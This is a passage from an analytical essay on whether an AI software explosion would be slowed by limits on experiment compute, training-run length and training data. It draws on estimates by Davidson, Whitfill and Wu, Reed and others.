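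The production function shows how a bottleneck can change from one type to the other. Take ρ = −0.2 and equal weights again, and suppose r is 3 and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of automated researchers. At first the doublings get faster, and the sixth takes three-quarters as long as the first. Then experiment compute starts to become the main constraint. The eleventh doubling takes nearly as long as the first, and the sixteenth takes 1.8 times as long.

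The acceleration in this example ends after about a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. How much this supports the sceptics depends on how long the first doubling takes. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 8.3 times as long as the first one, even though the process stops accelerating about halfway through. That is more than eight years if automated researchers need a year for their first doubling, but less than nine months if they need a month.

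## Computing power for experiments

A company can copy its automated researchers but not its chips, so a software explosion would strain its computing power for experiments first. In a typical experiment, researchers train a small model with and without a proposed change and compare how well the two versions predict text. They run these tests because they can rarely predict from theory whether a change will help.

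Automating AI research could leave very little computing power per researcher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about half a million tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If expert-level systems need as much compute to run as today's, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Split among 20 million AI researchers, that is $2,500 each for the year, enough to rent one high-end chip for about seven weeks. That money would have to pay for running the AI researchers as well as their experiments, and would leave nothing for serving customers.

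### Where research compute goes

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of it paid for final training runs, the runs that directly produced released models. The $5 billion comes from figures that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which include projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each final run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total.

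Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses these disclosures to calculate that final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. OpenAI's budget, however, was more than twenty times larger than either of theirs.

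The rest pays for test runs of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never release. Outsiders don't know the proportions, so it would be wrong to call the whole 90% "experiments". The percentages are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix failed jobs or prepare the next one, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of the computation performed.

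Companies clearly think experiments are worth a lot of money, but they might need fewer if research labor cost almost nothing and they could plan each experiment more carefully.

The Chinese figures offer a weak test of this. If experiments served mainly to discover ideas, companies behind the frontier could copy the leaders' ideas and skip most of the experiments. As expected, MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. Companies apparently still have to do a lot of testing when they copy an idea, though three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

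### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour. They collected yearly figures up to 2024 for OpenAI (from 2016), DeepMind (from 2014), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023).

Their method relies on prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily do the work of people, a company should respond by buying much more compute per employee. If every researcher needs a set amount of compute, the ratio should hardly change. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the response:

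ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per employee stays the same when σ is 0 and doubles when σ is 1. In the second case, the company's budget split between people and chips does not change. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, so compute per employee would grow sixfold. If σ is above 1, a fixed stock of chips does not cap research.

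As released models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated their estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

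Both results come from the growing share of budgets that went to compute. Computation was getting cheaper relative to researchers, so the extra spending on it suggests that it can replace them. But frontier-sized experiments were getting more expensive, so when compute is measured by how many of those experiments it can run, the same spending suggests that companies can't do without them.

The near-frontier estimate has a serious flaw, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant throughout the data, so the data can't be used to estimate how companies respond when that number changes. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, divided by three on one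 of them, which helps explain the suspiciously good fit.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that the ratio is far off, since OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on its final training runs. The error wouldn't affect the estimates if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

The data behind the raw-compute estimate are only slightly better. Headcounts include staff who do no research, many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used. The estimate falls to 1.49 if they leave out the years before 2020, and to 0.89 if they calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main one, but 0.89 is below the threshold. With equal weights on labour and compute, it implies a ceiling of about 325 times the current pace, which would still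 allow a very large acceleration.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems right. The disagreement is now more specifically about whether the experiments needed to test new ideas must grow in step with the largest models. A fixed stock of chips is a severe constraint if they must, but it may not be if small experiments remain informative.

### What counting compute does to r

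The same uncertainty affects r, the measure of returns to research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but plausible values range from about 0.4 to 3.2. If r stayed near the average of the central estimates and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

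Ho and Whitfill themselves point out that this leaves out the compute bottleneck. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies. If companies divide their money sensibly, a 1% increase in researchers alone then raises total research effort by only a third of a percent. So r has to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate, even if ρ is 0 and no ceiling exists. Equivalently, r divided by three has to exceed 1. The central estimates give only 0.4 to 0.6, so the feedback loop dies out.

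Those estimates measure research effort by counting published papers. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring it by OpenAI's growth since late 2022. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, which gives a weighted growth in research effort of about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year over the same period. This puts r just under 1 before the division by three. The true value could be higher, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

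However, dividing by three assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the computing power experiments need. If every gain in efficiency reduced it proportionally, the supply of experiments would grow along with the supply of researchers, and the threshold would return to 1. We can't determine from the existing data which case is closer to the truth.

Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments on research itself. A company could give teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also check how many algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. This would be expensive, and only a handful of companies could do it at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing the human teams with AI systems or, more cheaply still, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute,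 or both.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Small experiments are a good substitute for large ones only if improvements work about equally well at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important improvements did not.

Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the change to a new type of network, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76, which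 left a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

Most of the gap may come from differences that only appear in larger runs. Before 2017, the leading language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Its successor, the transformer, can refer back directly to any earlier part of the text. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy score, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to the scale of 2023 training runs, the transformer would need 352 times less compute than the LSTM at that scale.

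They attribute a further 3.7-fold saving to a change in how developers divide compute between larger networks and more training data. An influential recipe from 2020, which researchers corrected in 2022, made networks too large for the amount of data they learned from. This mistake wastes little compute in a small training run but a lot in a large one.

With the smaller improvements included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The transformer and the corrected recipe account for 10.4 of those doublings. Both are scale-dependent algorithms, meaning they help mainly, or only, in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that in very small runs, all the algorithmic progress of those years may have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement expected from chips over a decade.

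The exact numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so a small error in the trend becomes a large one at the scale of 2023 models. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The analysis stops in 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. But other work supports the general finding. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and concluded that the largest had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

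Automated researchers with little computing power for experiments may overlook algorithms whose advantages appear mainly at large scale. In a small enough test, the transformer looks like one modest improvement among many. Some algorithms might even perform worse than their predecessors at small scale but better at large scale, and a researcher who can run only small tests would reject them.

Scale dependence also makes historical trends harder to interpret. If companies stopped inventing and only trained ever larger versions of the same transformer, their models would appear to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM of matching size, but no more efficient than the previous year's transformer. The apparent gain would arise because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. If some of the familiar threefold yearly gain comes from this effect,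 that part would disappear once training runs stopped growing. Chan and colleagues note that the same effect would make existing estimates of r too high.

### When better algorithms stop paying

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme form of scale dependence with a toy model. Analysts usually treat an AI system's capability C as algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T. The toy model replaces this with:

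C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. The table shows what happens as algorithms improve.

| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Usual model, T = 100 | Toy model, T = 100 | Toy model, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

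With compute fixed at 100, the two models agree until A also reaches 100. After that, automated researchers may keep discovering better algorithms, but the company's training runs are too small to benefit from them. The next AI system is no more capable than the last, so it is no better at research. In the condition for acceleration, the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency falls from 1 to 0. Because r is multiplied by this response, the condition fails however high r is, which makes this a stopping bottleneck. If the company later obtains ten times the compute, capability can jump a hundredfold using algorithms it already has.

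The toy model also shows how we could misread past progress. If A had always been larger than T, good algorithms would never have been scarce, and capability would equal T × T. An analyst who divided capability by compute to measure algorithmic progress would get T, and would conclude that algorithms had improved at the same rate as compute, even though extra compute had produced all of the gains.

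No real algorithm has such a sharp cut-off, and the model leaves out research that makes finished systems cheaper to run. A company could still use that research to run more copies of its existing AI, even if training a better one had become impossible.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because training runs were getting larger. Nobody has a proven design for superintelligence that only needs more chips, because without those chips researchers have had little reason to look for one and no way to check that it works. If compute stopped growing, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

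There is some evidence that this kind of search can succeed. Cunningham and colleagues credit better algorithms with a 700-fold reduction between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is small by today's standards, so this progress did not depend on increasingly large tests. But the goal was to match a model that already existed. Getting far beyond human ability with a fixed amount of compute may be much harder. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependent algorithms can be part of a plausible argument for or against a software explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

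### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson argues in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks that experiments are the scarce input, and that a company can run more of them without buying chips.

One way around a shortage of computing power is to run smaller experiments and extrapolate. If a test with a thousandth of the frontier's compute is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand times as many. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from small ones. This can go wrong, as it did with the flawed 2020 recipe, which was extrapolated from experiments that were too small. But later researchers traced much of the error to specific mistakes, such as not counting some of the network's adjustable numbers, which more careful researchers might have avoided without any extra compute.

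Davidson's best evidence that algorithmic progress can rely on small experiments is historical. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it is weaker if measured algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues argue. The number of researchers also grew rapidly over that period, which may have partly made up for the drop in near-frontier experiments.

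Automated researchers could also choose their experiments better and stop each test as soon as its result was clear. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a large effect is plausible given how many experiments lead nowhere. However, better choices can only eliminate waste, so the gain is limited. If nineteen out of twenty experiments are currently useless, perfect judgement would make research twenty times more productive and no more. After that, progress would slow down again if ideas continued to get harder to find.

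Finally, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a company has 10,000 units of compute and a frontier training run takes 1,000, so it can run ten frontier-sized experiments. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the company can train the same model with 500 units and run twenty such experiments. Davidson thinks this undermines the original objection, because the number of experiments, which was supposed to be fixed, grows as algorithms improve.

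Better algorithms increase the number of relevant experiments only if experiments on the old model are still useful. The company will want to spend the full 1,000 units on its next, more capable model, and it still has enough compute for only ten experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu assume this in their near-frontier version, where better algorithms never increase the number of relevant experiments. Scale dependence makes the problem worse, because an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a large run may save much less in a small one.

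A long software explosion therefore needs small experiments to remain informative even as the gap between them and the best models grows. If they don't, better choices could still produce a large early speedup, but the gains would run out. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. The evidence doesn't justify a much narrower range.

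### The length of a training run

Even a company with plenty of compute for experiments has to wait for its training runs to finish. Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more. According to Epoch AI, the length of the largest runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expects them to stop getting longer around 2027, at about nine months.

A developer who starts a long training run commits to the algorithms and chips available at the start. If the model has to be ready by a certain date, starting earlier allows a longer run, but with less efficient technology. If efficiency improves at a continuous rate g, the amount of useful training in a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is about 1.4 per year, so the best length is about 8.6 months.

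The same formula suggests that training runs would become shorter during a fast takeoff. If algorithmic progress were ten times faster, g would be about 11.3 and the best run length would be only about a month. On the same chips, a one-month run uses about an eighth of the compute of an 8.6-month run, but algorithmic progress at that pace would make up for the eightfold loss in a little over two months. Today's runs are long partly because progress is slower.

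Some minimum would remain. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the "generation time", the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop. Many mathematical models assume that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next, and some of them predict that capabilities become infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time is fixed, however quickly the gains per generation grow. The generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

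A fixed training time rules out a literal singularity, but not necessarily a fast takeoff. Capabilities can still grow faster than exponentially if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Even with constant gains, five three-month generations that each increased effective compute tenfold would produce a 100,000-fold increase in 15 months. A fixed training time is therefore a serious obstacle to compressing years of progress into weeks, but a much smaller one to compressing them into a year or two.

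Developers can also avoid some of the waiting by fine-tuning an existing model, though Chan and colleagues consider the limits of this approach unclear. They can also use more chips for a shorter time. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so a company with a similar split could probably finish a run sooner by moving chips from experiments to training. Its researchers would then have fewer chips for experiments until the run ended.

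## Data and the ability to learn from few examples

Moving chips from experiments to training helps only if the model still has something useful to learn from. The assumption's second claim is that AI systems can learn what they need without data that only people or the outside world can supply. Davidson defends this claim in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He concludes that a shortage of data would slow a software explosion but not stop it, and he would be surprised if it made the explosion take more than twice as long.

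### Quantity, quality and coverage

A company can be short of data in three ways, which Davidson expects to matter at different times.

| Shortage | What is missing | Example | When it could slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data like the data the company already has | More encyclopedia articles, or more coding exercises of the same difficulty | Already, when models learn from text |
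| Quality | Better demonstrations of skills that the data already cover | An expert's worked solution to a hard mathematics problem | Already, and again once AI passes the best humans |
| Coverage | Skills that the data don't show | How to operate a machine in a factory | Before AI can do AI research, after it invents new techniques, and when it takes up other jobs |

AI could take considerably longer to match human researchers if its training data covers some research skills poorly. The internet contains a vast amount of code but little that demonstrates research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Developers fill such gaps with reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks with automatic scoring in which an AI system learns by trial and error. If skills learned in one environment transfer poorly to others, a company may have to build environments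 for most parts of a researcher's job.

Building training environments takes scarce experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that training a model to resist hidden malicious instructions requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there are only so many of them. Companies that try to go much faster, he said, "just produce slop". Companies also pay for scarce expertise in other fields. According to Forethought, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from.

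Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks this piecemeal work also suggests that practice in one area doesn't reliably improve models' performance in others. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) cites the environment builder Mechanize, where one engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes a single observed failure. If practice did carry over reliably, he would have expected AI companies to demonstrate it by now. A proponent of a fast takeoff can accept all this and predict a later start, since the plan is for automated researchers to invent a better way of learning. However, those researchers would still be limited to the current way of learning while they worked on it.

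### Why quantity drops out

Davidson thinks a software explosion doesn't need a growing supply of data. He describes software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. With a fixed stock of chips, a company couldn't train on vastly more data, and its researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment.

The claim about needing less data needs more support. Forecasters measure algorithmic efficiency as a saving in compute, and a method can save compute without saving any data. Davidson himself says it is unclear how much language model training has improved in sample efficiency, which is how few examples a learner needs to acquire a skill. This matters little as long as models can still learn more from existing text. If they have already learned most of what it contains, developers have to find ways to extract more from it or produce new text.

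Models can learn more from a fixed amount of text. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a set of models on the same 100 million tokens, had each new model learn partly from the one before it, and combined their predictions. After 960 passes over the text, the combined models did as well as a standard recipe would with 12.9 times as much text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that having a model rephrase its training text also helps, and that this gain adds to the one from combining models.

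Repeating data takes extra computation. Making 960 passes over 100 million tokens means processing 96 billion tokens to get the benefit of about 1.3 billion fresh ones. This is worthwhile for a company with spare chips, but a poor use of them during a software explosion, when chips are the scarce resource. Training can also take longer. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best results from repeated data can require a prohibitive number of training steps, which have to run one after another.

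### How much past progress came from better data

Forecasters usually call all progress that growth in compute doesn't explain "algorithmic". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this a bit of a misnomer, since some of the progress comes from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge attributes a large share of it to data. He points out that the Chinese model Qwen3 has practically the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests developers use to compare models.

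Millidge offered little hard evidence and proposed settling the matter by training old and new designs on old and new data with equal compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, did this with small models, using public designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If these savings were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the yearly rate reported for both changes together implies only about 15-fold, so the division between data and designs is less clean than the separate figures suggest.

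*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which shares an author with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress*, reaches a different conclusion using results from a public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible. Although the competition keeps the data the same, its results imply a gain of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or roughly 30-fold in total. Better data and better use of data might add another factor of ten. Much of that factor comes from training on enough text that none needs repeating, because OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on a small collection of text many times over. Using the same amount of higher-quality text accounts for perhaps a two- to fourfold gain.

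Both sets of results come from tiny models. Careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

The split between better data and better designs matters because estimates of r, the returns to research, come from past progress. Suppose r is 1.5, with data contributing 1 and designs 0.5. If data stopped improving, r would fall to 0.5, below the threshold of 1. If improving data took twice as much research as before, r would stay at 1.5 and progress would only be delayed. The dispute over data quality is largely about which of these would happen.

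Automated researchers might be good at this kind of work. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, notes that much past progress on data looks like something they could achieve by training small models on different selections of text and keeping whichever selection works best. But most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same web crawl, and researchers can filter a fixed stock only so many times before they need new data.

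### Above the level of the best humans

So far, developers have mostly improved data by extracting quality that already existed. They filter out bad web pages, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and turn real software into exercises by asking an AI system to rebuild it. Davidson's term for the best data that developers can easily get this way is the "human-quality ceiling". A skilled undergraduate's solution falls below the ceiling, while a future superintelligence's would be above it.

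AI systems have to make their own training data if it is to be better than what human experts can produce. One method is to let a model think about a problem for a very long time, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Another is to set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Experts already do this when they build an environment for a task they couldn't complete themselves, and the AI's successful attempts become examples that no human could have produced. So data quality isn't limited to the human level, at least where automatic scoring works.

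Training data becomes more expensive when it has to exceed human performance. A company can pay an expert for a demonstration to copy, but generating a superhuman one takes computing power that its researchers also need for experiments. Transformer cites guesses that companies already use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

Davidson expects progress to slow once, when AI passes the ceiling. He suggests the effect is small, because developers' data has been approaching the ceiling in many fields for some time and software progress hasn't obviously slowed there.

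### Techniques that nobody has written about

The ceiling concerns how well the data demonstrate a skill. AI systems that do research would also have gaps in their training data, because the new techniques they invent would make that data out of date.

Davidson's software explosion starts when a company's AI systems reach overall parity with its human researchers. The systems would be fast, numerous and well-read, but would probably still need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

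A current model can work with the transformer because it was trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. It would have learned much less from the original paper alone. If automated researchers invent a replacement for the transformer, the next model will have only a handful of AI-written papers about it to learn from. That model might be worse at working with the replacement than its predecessor was with the transformer, and so fall back below the level of human researchers.

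Davidson calls this the "paradigm tax". A company can have AI systems write millions of varied examples of the new technique in use, though models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. It can also try to make its systems learn from fewer examples, which would solve the underlying problem. Or it can avoid unfamiliar techniques and miss any gains they would have brought. All of these options slow progress.

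A reader commenting on the essay in Forethought's newsletter takes the problem more seriously than Davidson does. The reader argues that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so automated researchers may need to learn about as efficiently as humans before they can sustain an acceleration. Proponents then couldn't count on the software explosion to deliver sample efficiency, because sample efficiency would have to come first. Davidson's reply, in effect, is that AI systems can make up for slow learning with large numbers and constant checking, while humans handle the parts with the least data. It is an open question whether that works for research taste.

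### Whether the handicap stays the same

Davidson argues that data problems delay an explosion without stopping it because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half months, so the second is still four times faster than the first.

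The conclusion follows only if the handicap is constant. The table tests this with the slower explosion from the earlier example, in which each step takes 70% as long as the one before. The figures are in months.

| Handicap from data | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 33 |
| Always 50% | 18 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 50 |
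| Starts at 50%, then time per step grows by a further 20% each step | 18 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 65 |
| Starts at 50%, then time per step grows by a further 50% each step | 18 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 21.9 | 99 |

If the handicap grows 20% with each step, progress still accelerates, but the five steps take about twice as long as they would without data problems, which is the largest slowdown Davidson expects. If it grows 50%, each step takes longer than the last, and data becomes a stopping bottleneck. Acceleration ends when the handicap grows faster than the steps would otherwise shrink. In Davidson's own example, the handicap would have to more than quadruple between the two steps to end acceleration. If an explosion were only just accelerating, a small increase in the handicap would be enough to end it.

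The handicap could plausibly grow. More advanced skills tend to involve longer tasks, and if each attempt takes ten times as much computing power, the same chips produce a tenth as many attempts to learn from. The handicap could also shrink, because more capable systems should be better at making data, and more efficient learners need less of it. The paradigm tax in particular should fall as systems need fewer examples to learn.

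Davidson describes a scenario in which data problems strengthen the case for acceleration. If data quality gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the human ceiling, then past progress already includes a small slowdown every year. Those slowdowns would end once AI passed the ceiling, so r would be higher than past data suggest. He thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely. Nobody has measured the handicap at even two successive levels, so the claim that it is constant is an assumption, reasonable only as a default.

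### How few examples AI needs now

Measurements from 2026 differ greatly depending on the kind of learning. Besides learning during training, a model can learn "in context" once it is finished, by using information from earlier in the same session without any change to the network.

Language models still learn extremely inefficiently during training. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compared vocabulary reports for 1,841 young children with results from GPT-2-style models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. A child hears at most about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, while developers routinely train language models on trillions.

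Frank also found that children's word learning speeds up with experience far more than the models' does. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from a single trip to the zoo. Frank summarised this with an exponent that equals 1 if each hour of speech adds the same amount of evidence about a word at any age, and is higher if later hours add more. The average child's exponent was between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the dataset, while the models' exponents clustered around 1. Children's brains mature over these years, which explains some of the difference, but children also use the words they know to work out new ones. Standard training didn't produce anything similar in these small models.

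Learning in context has improved very quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve all the games, but the best models scored below 1% when the test appeared in March. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with humans, which makes it a fairly direct measure of learning from little experience.

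In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra, a later model, scored 62.7% on a non-public set with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between turns. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

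The big gain from preserving a model's reasoning is good evidence for one of the routes by which Davidson expects AI to match human sample efficiency. He thinks in-context learning could replace much of training if a model could carry forward rich internal "thoughts" as well as words. Professional work is very different from a small game, though. The games are self-contained, and a player can see quickly whether an action worked. A lawyer builds up knowledge over years, from cases that may take months to resolve.

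### Whether learning algorithms transfer

AI companies would reach the end of a software explosion with little data about most jobs, and a network trained for one job may be bad at another. Davidson argues that the network doesn't need to transfer as long as the learning algorithm does. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the same algorithm can learn Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play it. Researchers designed the transformer for text and then found that it also worked for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

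These examples support different parts of the claim. AlphaZero moves between games that have exact rules and a clear winner, and it can play as many practice games as it needs, but nobody can practise running a hospital that way. The transformer can learn from images, but it needs many of them, so its success in new fields doesn't show that efficient learning transfers too. Human learning is the best example because people learn many unrelated things from few examples. Even so, people developed mathematics, writing and professional training for human learners, and dropped whatever proved too hard to teach.

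Companies could deliberately select learning algorithms that transfer to new domains, an advantage over evolution, which did not select human learning for mathematics. They could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics problems, test it on World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software or a government's IT system, and keep whatever transferred. Davidson would add a few real-world tasks as a check.

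Reed doubts that researchers inside a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without trying them on a wide range of real problems. Davidson's procedure already includes some real problems, so the two disagree mainly about how many it would need and how long each would take to show clearly which algorithm was better. If an algorithm is meant to learn on the job over several months, even one realistic test takes several months.

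### Collecting data about the rest of the economy

A better learning algorithm still needs relevant data, and Reed argues that for most tasks it doesn't exist. The internet is full of descriptions and advice about negotiating, managing and selling, but it contains few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Coding is an exception because the work itself is text. He compares training for other tasks on descriptions and advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. An algorithm that needs a thousandth as much data doesn't help if there is no relevant data. He adds that some information, such as how customers will react to a product, doesn't exist until someone tries to sell the product.

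People learn jobs under these conditions, and an AI system with human sample efficiency could do the same by doing the work. Its copies could also share what they learned. So Reed's argument doesn't rule out superintelligence, and he doesn't think it does. It implies that AI would have to become superintelligent at most things while working in the outside world, and only as fast as that world responds.

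Davidson thinks the necessary data would take months to collect if people cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would capture about 333 person-years of experience, as much as 33 people gain in a decade.

The estimate assumes that AI already learns about as efficiently as people. If a person needs two years of experience to learn a job and an AI system needs 1,000 times as much, it would need 2,000 person-years, six times what the recordings provide. The recordings would also cover many workers, but none for longer than four months, so they wouldn't show a manager making a decision and dealing with the results two years later. Davidson accepts that for a role only one person fills, AI would have to shadow that person like an apprentice.

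Reed also expects the first attempt to fail. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to gather enough data to begin, and researchers would then have to learn how to use it. Three four-month rounds of recording, with two months between them to fix problems, would take 16 months. Reed thinks such delays would lengthen a takeoff by several years, but Davidson thinks AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

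Both timetables depend on companies being willing to share their data, and many have good reasons not to. A company's records of how it works may be its main advantage over its competitors. If it hands them over, an AI company can train a model on them and sell the resulting skill to everyone else. AI companies attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Davidson expects money to overcome most of this reluctance. An AI company could offer, perhaps in its own shares, more than a firm's expected future profits, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy. Or it could train a separate model for the firm's exclusive use, which would protect the firm's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than from pooled data.

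Davidson also gives an example in which a deal fails even though every firm would gain from it. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm controls the one missing ingredient and takes $4. The two that sold are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they started with, so no pair wants to sell first. A deal among all three isn't stable either, because an equal share of $9 is only $3, and any one firm could get $4 by refusing to sell.

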